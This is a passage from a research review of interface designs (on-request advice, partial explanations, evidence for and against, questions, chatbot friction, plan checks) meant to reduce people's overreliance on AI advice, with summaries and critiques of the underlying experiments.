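Letting people choose when to ask for advice can improve their decisions even if they never scrutinise the answer. *Is it auto or manual?*, by Liang, Donkin and Newell, describes a task in which people judge moving dots with help from an algorithm that is right 70 percent of the time. People are right on about 95 percent of the easier trials and 55 percent of the harder ones. If half the trials are hard and the algorithm is equally accurate on both kinds, the strategies compare as follows.

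| Strategy | Easy trials | Hard trials | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| Always ask and accept | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Ask and accept only on hard trials | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |

A person who asks for advice only on the hard trials does best because she knows when she needs help, although she accepts every error the algorithm makes on those trials. Liang and colleagues found that people used this kind of strategy in experiments with mammograms and moving dots, ignoring the algorithm on easier cases and relying on it on harder ones. But these people knew how accurate the algorithm was and had received feedback on their own performance. Radiologists can rarely compare their own accuracy with an algorithm's so clearly.

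The strategy also doesn't catch mistakes she makes confidently. If she is sure that an image is harmless, she has no reason to click, so she never learns that the AI flagged something. If the advice were only delayed, she would still see the flag.

### Asking almost every time

Giving advice only on request makes little difference if people request it in every case. Participants came close to asking every time in the experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). Across five studies, 3,132 participants were asked six hard questions about films, such as what colour the turtle is in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer.

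Marcoccia and colleagues chose small visual details that online text seldom mentions, because language models tend to invent answers about them. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. From the second study on, the researchers showed participants answers saved from the first, so everyone who got advice received a complete reply.

In the first two studies, participants could click to see the AI's answer. Without AI, participants declined to answer 36 percent of the questions in one study and 44 percent in the other. When they could request the AI's answer, they declined only 6 and 3 percent. The remaining studies also varied whether participants were paid for accuracy. In the paid groups, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and declining cost nothing. In the last study, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

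| How the advice appeared | Paid for accuracy | Declined: no AI → AI | Correct: no AI → AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| On request (third study) | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| On request (third study) | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| On request (fourth study) | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| On request (fourth study) | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| Automatically (fifth study) | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
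| Automatically (fifth study) | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have missed questions they would otherwise have answered correctly, not just guessed at ones they would have declined to answer. They were also much more confident. In the third study, average confidence among unpaid participants was 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without.

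This habit was expensive for paid participants. In the fourth study, those with AI answered 16 percent of the questions correctly, declined 8 percent, and got 76 percent wrong. At those rates, they would lose about 36 cents over six questions, compared with about 3 cents for paid participants without AI.

Requiring people to ask for the AI's advice offered little protection, mainly because they asked so often. In the fourth study, unpaid participants requested the AI's answer on an average of 5.27 of the six questions, and paid participants on 4.53. The fifth study gave the advice automatically but was otherwise nearly identical, so the two can be roughly compared, although the researchers did not randomly assign people between them. Accuracy was slightly higher when people had to ask (11 percent against 7 percent for unpaid participants, and 16 percent against 14 percent for paid participants).

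The questions on which people didn't ask for advice could account for this whole difference. Unpaid participants skipped the AI on about 12 percent of the questions. If they were right on 28 percent of those, like people without AI, and on 7 percent of the rest, like people who saw the advice automatically, they would be right on about 10 percent overall. The same calculation for paid participants gives about 17 percent. Both figures are close to the actual results, so there is no sign that people examined an answer more critically because they had asked for it. People may ask because they are engaged with the question or because they want somebody else to answer it.

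The payment results support the same conclusion. Payment made people ask for advice less often, but it also improved their accuracy when the advice appeared automatically. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from rejecting advice they had seen.

### What a wrong AI can and can't test

The choice of questions limits what these experiments can show about on-request designs. The AI was almost always wrong on them, so every rejection of its advice was likely to be an improvement, and there was hardly any right advice to underuse. The experiments can show that a request button fails to prevent overreliance, but not whether it would help or harm decisions overall with an AI that is usually right. With an AI that was more accurate about films than the participants, asking every time would have been sensible.

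It was also reasonable for participants to ask, since a chatbot might give the right answer when they didn't know, for example, the colour of a turtle. Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on three newer models, which often answered correctly on all but the hardest one.

Giving advice only on request can fail because people decide whether to ask by how unsure they are, which doesn't tell them whether the AI is right. In the moving-dots example, asking selectively works because the algorithm is as accurate on the hard trials as on the easy ones. The film questions, however, were hard for both the people and the AI. If a radiologist and her AI are both less accurate on faint shadows in dense tissue, she will ask for its advice mostly on the images where it is least reliable.

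How often people ask for advice also depends on the task. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people opened the chatbot on only slightly more than half of the puzzles, perhaps because they could try to work out a puzzle themselves, which is harder to do with the name of a forgotten film.

### Time, choice and scrutiny

Delaying the AI's advice protects the radiologist only if she spends the wait examining the image, and a hospital can't tell from its records whether she did. When the advice appears only on request, a radiologist who never requests it can't follow the AI's errors but also gets none of its help. The hospital can, however, count her requests, and a request rate near 100 percent would show that the design has changed very little.

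Neither delaying the advice nor giving it only on request guarantees that people will think before they see it or scrutinize it afterward. A design that makes people decide first at least records an answer that the AI's category can contradict. Tan and colleagues propose, but did not test, a middle course that uses the pause to ask people what they would expect a good answer to include. Users would then have something to do while they wait and something to compare the advice with when it arrives.

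## Giving part of the answer, evidence or a question instead of a verdict

Decide-first, delay and on-request designs change when the AI's advice appears. A designer can instead change what the advice contains, so that people have to do some of the reasoning themselves. This addresses the weakness Buçinca and colleagues saw in ordinary explanations, that people who already have the answer rarely work through the reasons for it.

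### One mammogram, four kinds of advice

Suppose the radiologist has to decide whether to call a patient back for further tests. The AI has found a mass in the left breast with a partly blurred edge and predicts that the patient should be called back. A simple explanation interface would show the prediction and the finding at once: "Call back. Mass in the left breast with a partly blurred edge, which is more common in cancers." The software could present the same finding in four other ways.

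| | What the software shows | What she has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Partial explanation | "Call back. There is a mass in the left breast." | What makes the mass suspicious |
| Evidence without a recommendation | "Mass in the left breast. Part of its edge is blurred, which is more common in cancers." | Whether this is enough to call the patient back |
| Question | "If part of a mass's edge is blurred, does it follow that the patient needs more tests?" | Whether the conclusion follows from the evidence |
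| Evidence for and against | "For cancer: part of the edge is blurred. Against: the mass is oval and has not grown in two years." | Which evidence weighs more |

Now suppose that the AI is wrong, and the edge only looks blurred because healthy tissue overlaps it. With the partial explanation, the radiologist may search the mass for a reason and notice the overlap, but she can also just accept the verdict, which is still on the screen. If she gets only the evidence, she has no verdict to accept, but she may accept without checking that the edge is blurred and reason her way to the AI's wrong conclusion. The list for and against at least gives her a reason for doubt before she has checked anything. If the AI had missed the mass, none of these displays would include it.

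### Partial explanations of routes and corrections

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested partial explanations in two experiments with people recruited online. In the first, 264 people looked for the path with the smallest total length through a weighted graph, a network of points where each connection has a number for its length. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar mistakes in short texts.

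Participants in both experiments got a suggested solution with no explanation, with a full explanation or with a partial one. In the small network above, a full explanation might give both totals, while a partial one might give only the total of 7 and leave the person to add up the other route.

Partial explanations significantly reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. If the gap in a partial explanation made people think, and the thinking helped them catch errors, partial explanations should have reduced overreliance more than full ones. The results fit a simpler account, in which any explanation helps people check a suggestion and a longer one helps more.

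Full explanations worked here, though they had often failed elsewhere. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations from a language model made people rely more on its answers, whether these were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanations contained inconsistencies. The difference may arise because a person can check the length of a route by adding a few numbers, whereas a fluent paragraph may be as hard to check as the answer it supports. Where an explanation makes checking easy, leaving part of it out removes useful help. It may also cause underreliance, if people can't fill the gap and doubt a correct suggestion as a result.

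Task difficulty also affected how people used the designs. De Jong (2026) reports in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that participants engaged with the forcing step when they felt able to reason for themselves and relied on the AI's suggestion when they did not. Partial explanations therefore seem to have the least effect on problems where people feel most dependent on the AI.

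People with a high Need for Cognition benefited more from the AI's explanations and performed better as a result. That finding covers explanations in general, so it doesn't show that leaving out part of an explanation helped these people.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Partial explanations still come with a verdict, but Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested what happens when the software gives only its reasons. They also measured whether people learned anything from the AI's help, which had mostly not been measured in the experiments on reliance. They used learning partly as a measure of thinking, since people are unlikely to remember an explanation they never processed.

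Participants saw pairs of meals and chose the one with more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on a single fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. Every fact came up in three different questions. The first measured what the participant already knew, the second came with some form of help, and the third tested whether the participant could now use the fact without help. Each person answered 24 questions covering eight facts, in random order.

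Gajos and Mamykina ran three experiments, each with a different kind of AI help. In every experiment, participants also answered some questions under two comparison conditions without AI. In one, they learned only whether their answer was right, and in the other, they then also read an explanation.

The researchers measured improvement as normalised change, the share of the possible gain that a person achieved:

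change = (later score − first score) / (1 − first score).

Someone who goes from answering half the questions correctly to answering three-quarters correctly has a change of 0.5. If the score falls, the formula divides by the first score instead, so a drop to zero counts as −1. The table gives the averages.

| AI help | People | Change while helped | Change afterwards | Afterwards, told only right or wrong | Afterwards, also given an explanation |
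|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation together | 251 | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Decide-first, then both | 268 | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three kinds of AI help improved people's decisions while they had it. But only the explanation without a recommendation helped them learn significantly more than finding out whether they were right. They learned about as much from it as from reading an explanation after answering, which earlier research had shown to be an effective way to teach these facts.

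People who saw only the explanation also decided no worse in the moment. Their average change while helped was the highest of the three, but the figures in that column are only roughly comparable because each kind of help was tested in a separate experiment. Most people in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers, while most in the explanation-only experiment were paid through Mechanical Turk. Gajos and Mamykina repeated the explanation-only experiment entirely with volunteers (the paper gives both 270 and 300 as the number) and got the same results, so payment probably doesn't explain the learning.

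The researchers had expected the decide-first design to help people learn too. They suggest that it may reduce overreliance by making people reflect on what they already know and stick to it, instead of combining it with what the AI provides. The radiologists in the study by Fogliato and colleagues fit this description, as they almost never revised a diagnosis after seeing the AI's flags.

However, having the answer can't be the whole reason people failed to learn. In the comparison condition with explanations, participants answered, found out whether they were right and read the same sort of explanation, and they learned a lot. Participants in the decide-first design got nearly the same information in the same order but showed no measurable learning. The main difference was that the comparison condition presented the information as a correction, while the decide-first design presented it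 as the opinion of an AI that was "right most of the time but not always". People may pay more attention to an explanation when they know it concerns a mistake they have made. The visual design may also have contributed, since green arrows pointed to the explanation in the explanation-only condition but to the answer with the other kinds of AI help.

The AI in these experiments never made a mistake, despite what participants were told, so the results don't show whether leaving out the recommendation reduces overreliance. A person who reasons correctly from a false explanation will still get the wrong answer, and may remember the explanation afterwards.

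### Why learning counts separately

Suppose two versions of the radiologist's software lead to equally accurate decisions today, but one of them also makes her better at reading mammograms. A study that measured only her accuracy while using the software would find no difference between the versions. The difference would appear when the software is down, when she moves to a clinic that doesn't have it, or when a new kind of scanner makes the AI less reliable.

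Her extra skill would barely affect her accuracy while she had the AI. For example, it might make her 6 points more accurate both on her own and when the AI is wrong, but no more accurate when the AI is right. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, her overall accuracy would rise by only 0.1 × 6, or 0.6 points. Few experiments could detect a change that small, so researchers who want to measure skill have to test people without the AI.

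In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment with 628 people that measured decision-making skill as its main outcome. They argue that most AI explanations are "unilateral", meaning that they justify the AI's choice without considering what the user thinks. Their software instead predicted the choice a person would probably make and explained how the AI's choice differed from it.

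In the mammogram example, a unilateral explanation would be that the edge of the mass is blurred. A contrastive explanation might be, "The oval shape may make this look harmless, but part of the edge is blurred," which addresses the mistake a less experienced reader is likely to make.

People who got contrastive explanations became significantly better at deciding on their own than people who got unilateral ones, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. A study that measured only immediate accuracy would have missed this benefit. The result also suggests that designers don't have to hide the AI's choice for people to learn from it. The method depends on predicting the person's choice well, since people learn little from an explanation of a mistake they weren't going to make.

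The nutrition experiments measured learning within a single short session. In the first experiment, the median paid participant finished in six minutes. Whether the effect would last for months is unknown. De Jong points out that most research on AI-assisted decisions has the same limitation. The few longer studies, he adds, mostly track whether people rely on the AI appropriately, which can improve while their own judgment gets worse. One exception he cites is a study that followed chess players who used AI feedback. Whether they improved or stagnated depended on how they chose to engage with it.

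### Turning the explanation into a question

A question can contain the same information as an explanation but leave the conclusion to the reader. For example, a reader might see the claim "Everyone I know who took this supplement got better, so it works." The software could explain the flaw, which is that these people might have recovered anyway. It could instead ask, "If people got better after taking the supplement, does it follow that the supplement cured them?", and the reader would have to find the flaw to answer.

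In an experiment reported in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), 204 people judged whether statements were logically sound (210 according to MIT Media Lab's project page, *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*). They were more accurate when the AI framed its explanation as a question than when it explained directly why a statement was sound or flawed.

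This is good evidence that a question can be more effective than a statement of the same material. But the flaws were errors of logic, which a careful reader can find in the text. A radiologist may see at once that a blurred edge doesn't always mean cancer and still be unable to tell whether the edge in front of her is blurred. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, which presents the technique to designers as an example to follow, warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and recommends testing them with a system's actual users.

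*Questions* (2025) proposes a "reflection machine" that would ask a decision-maker about the pending decision, including the AI's recommendation, and offers a taxonomy, inspired by Socratic dialogue, of questions it could ask. De Jong worries that people who see the same prompts repeatedly will learn to answer them without thinking, much as they dismiss familiar computer warnings.

Asking a question can also make people less careful, as Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Is That Clear?* They studied clarifying questions, which a chatbot asks to learn what the user wants before it answers. In their experiment, 180 people each made three everyday decisions with a chatbot, such as choosing a smart lock that could be installed within a week. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. One of the chatbot's three recommendations met every stated requirement,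 and the other two each broke one, for example by proposing a two-week installation.

| | No questions | Clarifying questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reviewing a recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |

Answering questions mainly made people more willing to accept the chatbot's recommendations, whether sound or faulty. Their ability to tell the two apart hardly changed (d′ rose from about 0.56 to 0.66). People accepted 60 percent of faulty recommendations when the fault was in a part of the decision they had answered a question about, and 43 percent when it was elsewhere.

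Part of this increase was reasonable. The chatbot used people's answers, so its recommendations suited them better, and some people who weren't asked questions may have requested changes only because a recommendation didn't match their taste. But better-matched recommendations can't explain why people who answered questions also spent less time looking for broken requirements, or why they missed more faults close to the questions they had answered. In Zheng and colleagues' study, the chatbot asked people what they wanted, which gave them no reason to examine the recommendation and may have made them feel that the chatbot had understood them. To answer Danry and colleagues' questions about whether a conclusion followed, people had to examine the reasoning.

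### Evidence for and against each option

Suppose the radiologist thinks the mass is a harmless cyst. A forcing step might make her study the AI's reasons for suspecting cancer, but she would learn little from them about whether it could be a cyst. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) makes this criticism of cognitive forcing in general. He grants that it makes people engage with a decision and helps them understand the AI's choice, but he calls it "recommendation-driven" because the software explains only the option the AI picked and offers no help with the others.

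Miller proposes "evaluative AI" as an alternative to software that recommends an answer. A radiologist, for example, names a possible diagnosis, and the software shows her the evidence for and against it. She can do the same for other diagnoses, compare them and decide, possibly without ever getting a recommendation. The proposal draws on cognitive science research showing that people often reason by considering several hypotheses and weighing the evidence for each.

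To build such a system, designers need a way to measure how strongly a piece of evidence supports a hypothesis. One option is the weight of evidence, which compares how common a finding is when the hypothesis is true with how common it is when the hypothesis is false:

weight = ln (probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true / probability if it is false).

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero means the finding is irrelevant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 percent of cancerous masses have a partly blurred edge but only 5 percent of harmless ones do. The ratio is 8, so a blurred edge has a weight of about +2.1 for cancer. If 20 percent of cancerous masses are oval and 60 percent of harmless ones are, an oval shape has a weight of about −1.1.

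If the two findings are independent within each group of masses, their weights add up to about +1.0, which multiplies the odds of cancer by 8/3. If one such mass in ten is cancerous, the odds rise from 1:9 to about 2.7:9, a probability of 23 percent. An ordinary AI might report only the 23 percent, or a recommendation based on it. Evaluative AI would show the two weights separately. If the radiologist then saw that overlapping tissue had caused the blur, she could discard the +2.1 and keep the other weight, which she couldn't do with a single verdict.

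Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a version of this approach that used the weight of evidence to show people the evidence for and against each hypothesis. They compared it with an AI that gave recommendations and with one that gave only explanations, much like Gajos and Mamykina's design. People decided more accurately with the evidence than with either alternative and relied on the AI less, though underreliance was slightly higher than with recommendations.

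This is one of the more encouraging results on forcing people to reason, because overall accuracy improved and reliance fell. The comparison with explanations alone suggests that people benefited from seeing evidence about several options, beyond any benefit of having no verdict to accept. But the small rise in underreliance would do more harm with a more accurate AI. Miller, who proposed the approach, also helped test it, so independent replications would be valuable.

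Researchers have also built tools of this kind for medicine. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents one that identifies features in photographs of skin and shows how each counts for or against various diagnoses, including cancer. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) reports a long-running case study in a clinic. It notes that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. It describes the approach as best suited to expert decisions with serious consequences, when the expert has time to explore the options.

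### When a person cannot finish the reasoning

The main objection to all of these designs is that they assume the person knows enough to complete the reasoning. Suppose an AI is right on 85 percent of mammograms. An experienced radiologist who sees only the AI's evidence might be right on 90 percent, 5 points better than if she had always followed its verdict. A first-year resident who sees the same evidence but doesn't know how much weight to give a blurred edge might be right on 65 percent, 20 points worse than if she had always followed the verdict.

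The kind of mistake the resident makes depends on whether she can still see the AI's recommendation. With a partial explanation, she can give up on working out the missing part and accept the recommendation, right or wrong, as de Jong and colleagues' participants tended to do on problems they didn't feel able to solve. With evidence alone, she has no recommendation to accept, so she is more likely to miss out on advice that would have been right.

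Gajos and Mamykina's participants did well without a recommendation despite having no special expertise in nutrition, but the software left them very little to work out. Someone who reads that avocados are a significant source of fat can tell which of two meals contains more fat by noticing which one includes avocado. Even so, people with a high Need for Cognition learned more from the explanations (0.388) than people with a low one (0.255, p = 0.02). This experiment compared the two groups directly, unlike the 2021 meal experiment. However, Need for Cognition measures how much people enjoy thinking, not how much they know.

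*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compares tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong answer without its reasoning, the tutors were wrong 66.0 percent of the time and the others 75.5 percent. Without AI suggestions, the two groups did not differ significantly on these questions, so the tutors' expertise seems to have helped them resist bad advice more than it helped them find the answer. When the AI added its written reasoning, the tutors' advantage was no longer significant. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* cites research in which people without expertise relied more heavily on AI as tasks became more complex.

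Such designs can still help on hard problems. *Graphionale* (2026) reports an experiment in which diagrams showed the structure of an AI's argument. In the verbal reasoning task, the diagrams helped people correct the AI's errors only on hard questions, and only if they had a high Need for Cognition. De Jong and colleagues' participants, by contrast, tended to give up on problems that felt too hard. This may be because a diagram adds structure that people can reason with, while a partial explanation removes some of it.

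*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gives a similar account of when incomplete help works. In one of its experiments, the AI offered two possible answers instead of one. A right answer among the two could help by directing people to the relevant part of a long text, where they could check it. But when both were wrong, they sometimes misled people on tedious questions that a careful person could have solved alone. People apparently used the two answers as a shortcut, as they would have used a single wrong answer.

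People with little knowledge may also have the most to gain from reasoning for themselves. De Jong suggests that withholding an AI's suggestions could help novices develop independent judgment, while experts who can already evaluate the advice might just find the extra work tedious. If so, the resident who makes more mistakes when given only the evidence could also learn the most from it. A hospital could let her practise on old mammograms with known diagnoses, where her mistakes would not harm a patient.

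## Forcing functions for chatbots, AI-written plans and agents

Most of the experiments described above gave people one answer at a time to accept or reject. A whole letter drafted by a chatbot is not as simple to agree with, and neither is the work of an agent, an AI system that carries out a series of actions on its own, such as searching websites and filling in forms.

The radiologist's software might draft her entire report instead of proposing a category. If the draft makes 20 statements about the image, she may keep 17, reword two and delete one. If one of the 17 is wrong, she has relied on the draft too much, but she has neither accepted nor rejected it as a whole. The error is also harder to find among 19 other statements. To be sure of catching it, she would have to check every statement against the image, which could take as long as writing the report herself.

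There is also more reason to make people check a long output than a single statement, though each check takes them more effort. If an AI has a 98 percent chance of getting each statement right, a forcing step on a single statement improves overall accuracy only if it raises accuracy on wrong statements by more than 49 times as much as it lowers accuracy on right ones. If a report has 20 such statements, with independent errors, and counts as right only when all of them are, the AI gets 67 percent of reports right. The gain on wrong reports then has to be only about twice the loss on right ones.

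### Measuring reliance on a text

Liu and colleagues measured reliance on a text by planting errors in it. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) instead measured how closely people's writing resembled the AI's.

Welzel and Vincent had 47 participants read a short story by O. Henry and write one analytical and one creative response to it. Each participant saw an AI suggestion for at least one of the two tasks. The researchers compared every response with the AI's text for that task. Responses by people who had not seen the text served as a baseline, because two people who write about the same story will use some of the same words.

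People who saw a fully written answer wrote texts closer to it in wording and sentiment. In the creative task, the AI offered only key points and an outline, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a complete answer from the effect of the task. The suggestions also contained no errors. A person who borrows a good sentence has been influenced by the AI but has not overrelied on it, so similarity scores can't measure overreliance the way planted errors can.

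Welzel and Vincent then built a text editor that shows writers, as they type, how similar their text is to the AI's. Four students tried it while thinking aloud, and it seemed to make them more aware of what they were reusing. The editor doesn't require writers to act on the similarity score, and a trial with four people is too small to show whether they would.

### Adding friction to a chatbot

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested six ways of making each exchange with a chatbot more demanding. Some resemble designs from earlier sections. User Echo is a decide-first design, and Elenchus replaces answers with questions.

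Twenty-four people each wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power. They wrote one with each of the six designs, one with an ordinary chatbot and one alone. After each paragraph, they rated how much the writing felt like their own. The table gives the average ratings, calculated from the reported differences from the ordinary chatbot.

| Version | How it works | Ownership (1 to 5) |
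|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | Replies immediately and in full | 2.00 |
| Hold Reveal | The reply is readable only while the user holds down four keys | 3.00 |
| User Echo | The user drafts an answer before the chatbot replies | 3.04 |
| Timer Lockout | The reply is visible for 15 seconds at a time | 3.21 |
| Less is More | The chatbot writes one sentence per turn | 3.38 |
| Think Multiplier | The user writes at least 20 words and gets back about half as many | 3.92 |
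| Elenchus | The chatbot only asks questions | 4.25 |
| No chatbot | The user writes alone | 4.71 |

All six designs significantly increased people's sense of ownership compared with the ordinary chatbot, but also their workload and the time they took. The average paragraph took 3.2 minutes with the ordinary chatbot, 6.1 with Elenchus and 6.6 with Think Multiplier.

Chen and Gero also tested how well people remembered what they had written. Participants first did a set of arithmetic problems to clear their short-term memory, then wrote down as much of each paragraph as they could. On a scale from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.38 for the paragraph written with the ordinary chatbot, about 0.78 for the one written with Elenchus and 0.88 for the one written alone. All six designs except User Echo improved recall significantly.

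Participants then had to identify a sentence they had written among four options, one of which was a paraphrase of it. They succeeded 63 percent of the time with the ordinary chatbot. They did significantly better only with Less is More and Elenchus. The reported gains imply that all 24 people recognised their sentence with Less is More and 23 did with Elenchus. With both designs, people put the paragraph together themselves.

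The result for User Echo fits Gajos and Mamykina's nutrition experiments, in which people who decided first didn't measurably learn from the AI's explanations. Chen and Gero suggest that after people contributed an idea, the chatbot could still give them fairly complete prose to adopt. If so, asking for people's views first doesn't ensure that they will read what follows carefully. But the experiment had only 24 participants, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

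People who wrote without a chatbot, however, felt the most ownership, remembered the most and finished faster on average than with any of the frictions. Ownership and recall may therefore mostly reflect how much of the paragraph a person wrote. A chatbot that discouraged everyone from using it would score well on both. The frictions might still be worthwhile for longer tasks that people can't easily do alone, but the experiment didn't test such tasks.

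Chen and Gero also didn't measure overreliance. They planted no errors and chose topics that required no factual knowledge, so the results don't show whether friction helps people notice a chatbot's mistakes.

### Complying without thinking

The logs from this experiment do show how two participants got around the forcing step. Chen and Gero had expected participants to pad their prompts to reach Think Multiplier's 20-word minimum, so the software didn't count repeated words. One participant met the minimum by adding strings of single letters instead, and another by pasting the chatbot's earlier replies into new prompts.

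Other people adapted in ways that kept them involved. With Less is More, one participant asked for a thesis statement, then a first claim, an explanation, evidence and examples. The participant chose the argument's structure and the chatbot wrote the sentences. People sent an average of 6.0 messages with this design, compared with 2.1 with the ordinary chatbot.

With Hold Reveal and Timer Lockout, people often asked for shorter replies they could take in before the text disappeared. Some gave up on the reply and wrote the paragraph themselves. One participant described focusing on the sudden loss of information instead of the argument. This suggests that making replies hard to read can lead people to use them less without helping people judge them better.

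Whether friction helped also depended on what a person wanted from the chatbot at that moment. One participant had already decided what to argue and wanted supporting facts, but Elenchus kept asking questions. The same questions could have been useful to someone still forming an opinion.

### Questioning an AI's plan

Many AI tools write a plan for a long task and then follow it. A tool asked to analyse customer reviews might list six steps, from grouping the complaints to recommending changes, and then write the analysis. A bad step leads to a bad passage in the analysis. The plan is much shorter than the analysis, so it seems a good place to make people look for mistakes.

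Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They recruited 214 people online in the UK and the US and gave them five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written in advance. Three of the plans contained an error, which carried over into the draft.

| Task | Length of draft | Error in the plan |
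|---|---|---|
| Library notice (warm-up) | 45 words | None |
| Analysis of product reviews | 521 words | A wrong step |
| Persuasive essay | 651 words | None |
| Rewritten council minutes | 510 words | A missing step |
| News summary | 118 words | Irrelevant extra steps |

Participants read the plan and the draft and rated how ready they were for use. They then went through one of four versions of the next step:

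- In the version without forcing, they clicked a "Proceed" button.
- In the assumptions version, they picked a step of the plan and said what the AI must have assumed when it included that step. They could choose an answer from a list or write their own.
- In the what-if version, they picked the most critical step and said how the result might change if that step failed or were different.
- The combined version asked about assumptions and then asked the what-if question.

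Afterward, participants rated the output again and wrote feedback on it, with a bonus offered for good feedback. Ghosh and colleagues read the feedback to see whether each person had noticed the error. They counted participants who accepted a flawed output as overreliant and those who rejected a sound one as underreliant.

Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group, and only the difference between these two was significant (p = 0.008). Neither question therefore did significantly better or worse than the "Proceed" button. Overall accuracy followed the same pattern, with a significant difference only between the assumptions and what-if groups (p = 0.04). Underreliance did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

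According to the paper's abstract, asking about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance", which suggests an improvement over having no forcing step. The raw comparisons support only the claim that it worked better than asking "what if". They don't rule out the possibility that the assumptions question did nothing and the what-if question made overreliance slightly worse.

The significant result is also less certain than its p-value suggests. The reported effect size implies that the test counted 285 separate judgments, three from each of the 95 people in the two groups. But someone who misses one error is probably more likely to miss another, so these judgments provide less information than 285 independent ones.

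### A contradiction in the adjusted results

Ghosh and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that accounts for repeated judgments by the same person and for differences between tasks and between people. It should have settled the question, but its results are exactly the opposite. The last column of the table shows what the model's figures would be if it had accidentally counted wrong judgments instead of right ones.

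| Version | Accuracy in the raw data | Accuracy according to the model | Accuracy if the model counted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Highest | 33% | 67% |
| Combined | Second | 42% | 58% |
| No forcing | Third | 52% | 48% |
| What-if | Lowest | 58% | 42% |

In the model as printed, people were much less accurate when asked about assumptions than when shown the "Proceed" button. Yet the paper describes the model's results as consistent with the raw results.

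The most likely explanation is that the score was reversed. The model also shows people doing better on the tasks with planted errors, but in the raw data they did worse on them. For people who changed their readiness rating, the appendix treats a lower number from the same kind of model as a sign of fewer mistakes, which makes sense only if the model measured mistakes.

If the score was reversed, the experiment's result is stronger than its main text reports. The odds of a wrong judgment would be less than half as high with the assumptions question as without forcing (an odds ratio of 0.45, p = 0.002). But the appendix also gives p = 0.33 for the difference between the same two groups after a correction for multiple comparisons. It gives p = 0.06 for the difference between the assumptions and combined groups, although that difference is half as large. A reversed score wouldn't explain these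 inconsistencies. Unless Ghosh and colleagues publish a correction, the experiment is weak evidence that questions about a plan reduce overreliance compared with no questions.

### Why asking about assumptions might work better

Ghosh and colleagues think assumptions are easier to examine because each step of a plan already contains them. A person can check an assumption against the task description. To answer a what-if question, the person has to imagine a different plan and work out its consequences, which takes more effort and may not lead to the error.

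Interviews with 12 other people give some support to this account. One participant had skimmed a draft and didn't know where to start checking it, but when asked about assumptions, noticed that a step of the plan relied on information that wasn't in the source material. The questions also made people read plans they might have skipped. Before any forcing step, five of the 12 had concentrated on the draft, and three had treated the plan as a reference to consult when needed.

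A simpler explanation for the difference, though, is that the assumptions group got extra information about the plan. GPT-4o had written the possible answers to the assumptions questions separately for each step of each plan, while the what-if questions used a fixed template. This information may have helped the group more than the kind of thinking did. An experimenter could test this by giving both groups equally specific answers to choose from.

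The comparison condition also differed somewhat from an ordinary interface, because everyone had to rate the plan and draft before the forcing step, including the people who then just clicked "Proceed". They had already stopped to form a judgment, so the experiment may understate how much a question would help people who hadn't.

The helpfulness ratings for the what-if and assumptions versions of the questions did not differ significantly, despite the abstract's claim that users found the what-if version more helpful. People rated only the combined version as significantly more helpful than the others, although it did not make them measurably more accurate. In the interviews, six people preferred the assumptions version and four preferred the what-if version.

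### Revealing code one step at a time

A plan can also structure the work before any output appears. In *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code for Enhanced Learning*, Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared several such techniques for people learning to program with AI. According to Chen and Gero, the techniques required learners, for example, to explain the AI's code, predict what it would do or trace how it ran.

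According to Ghosh and colleagues, the most effective was "Lead and Reveal", in which learners reason through the structure of a solution step by step before they see the complete code. For a program that averages a list of numbers, a learner might first say that the numbers have to be added up, and then see the lines that add them.

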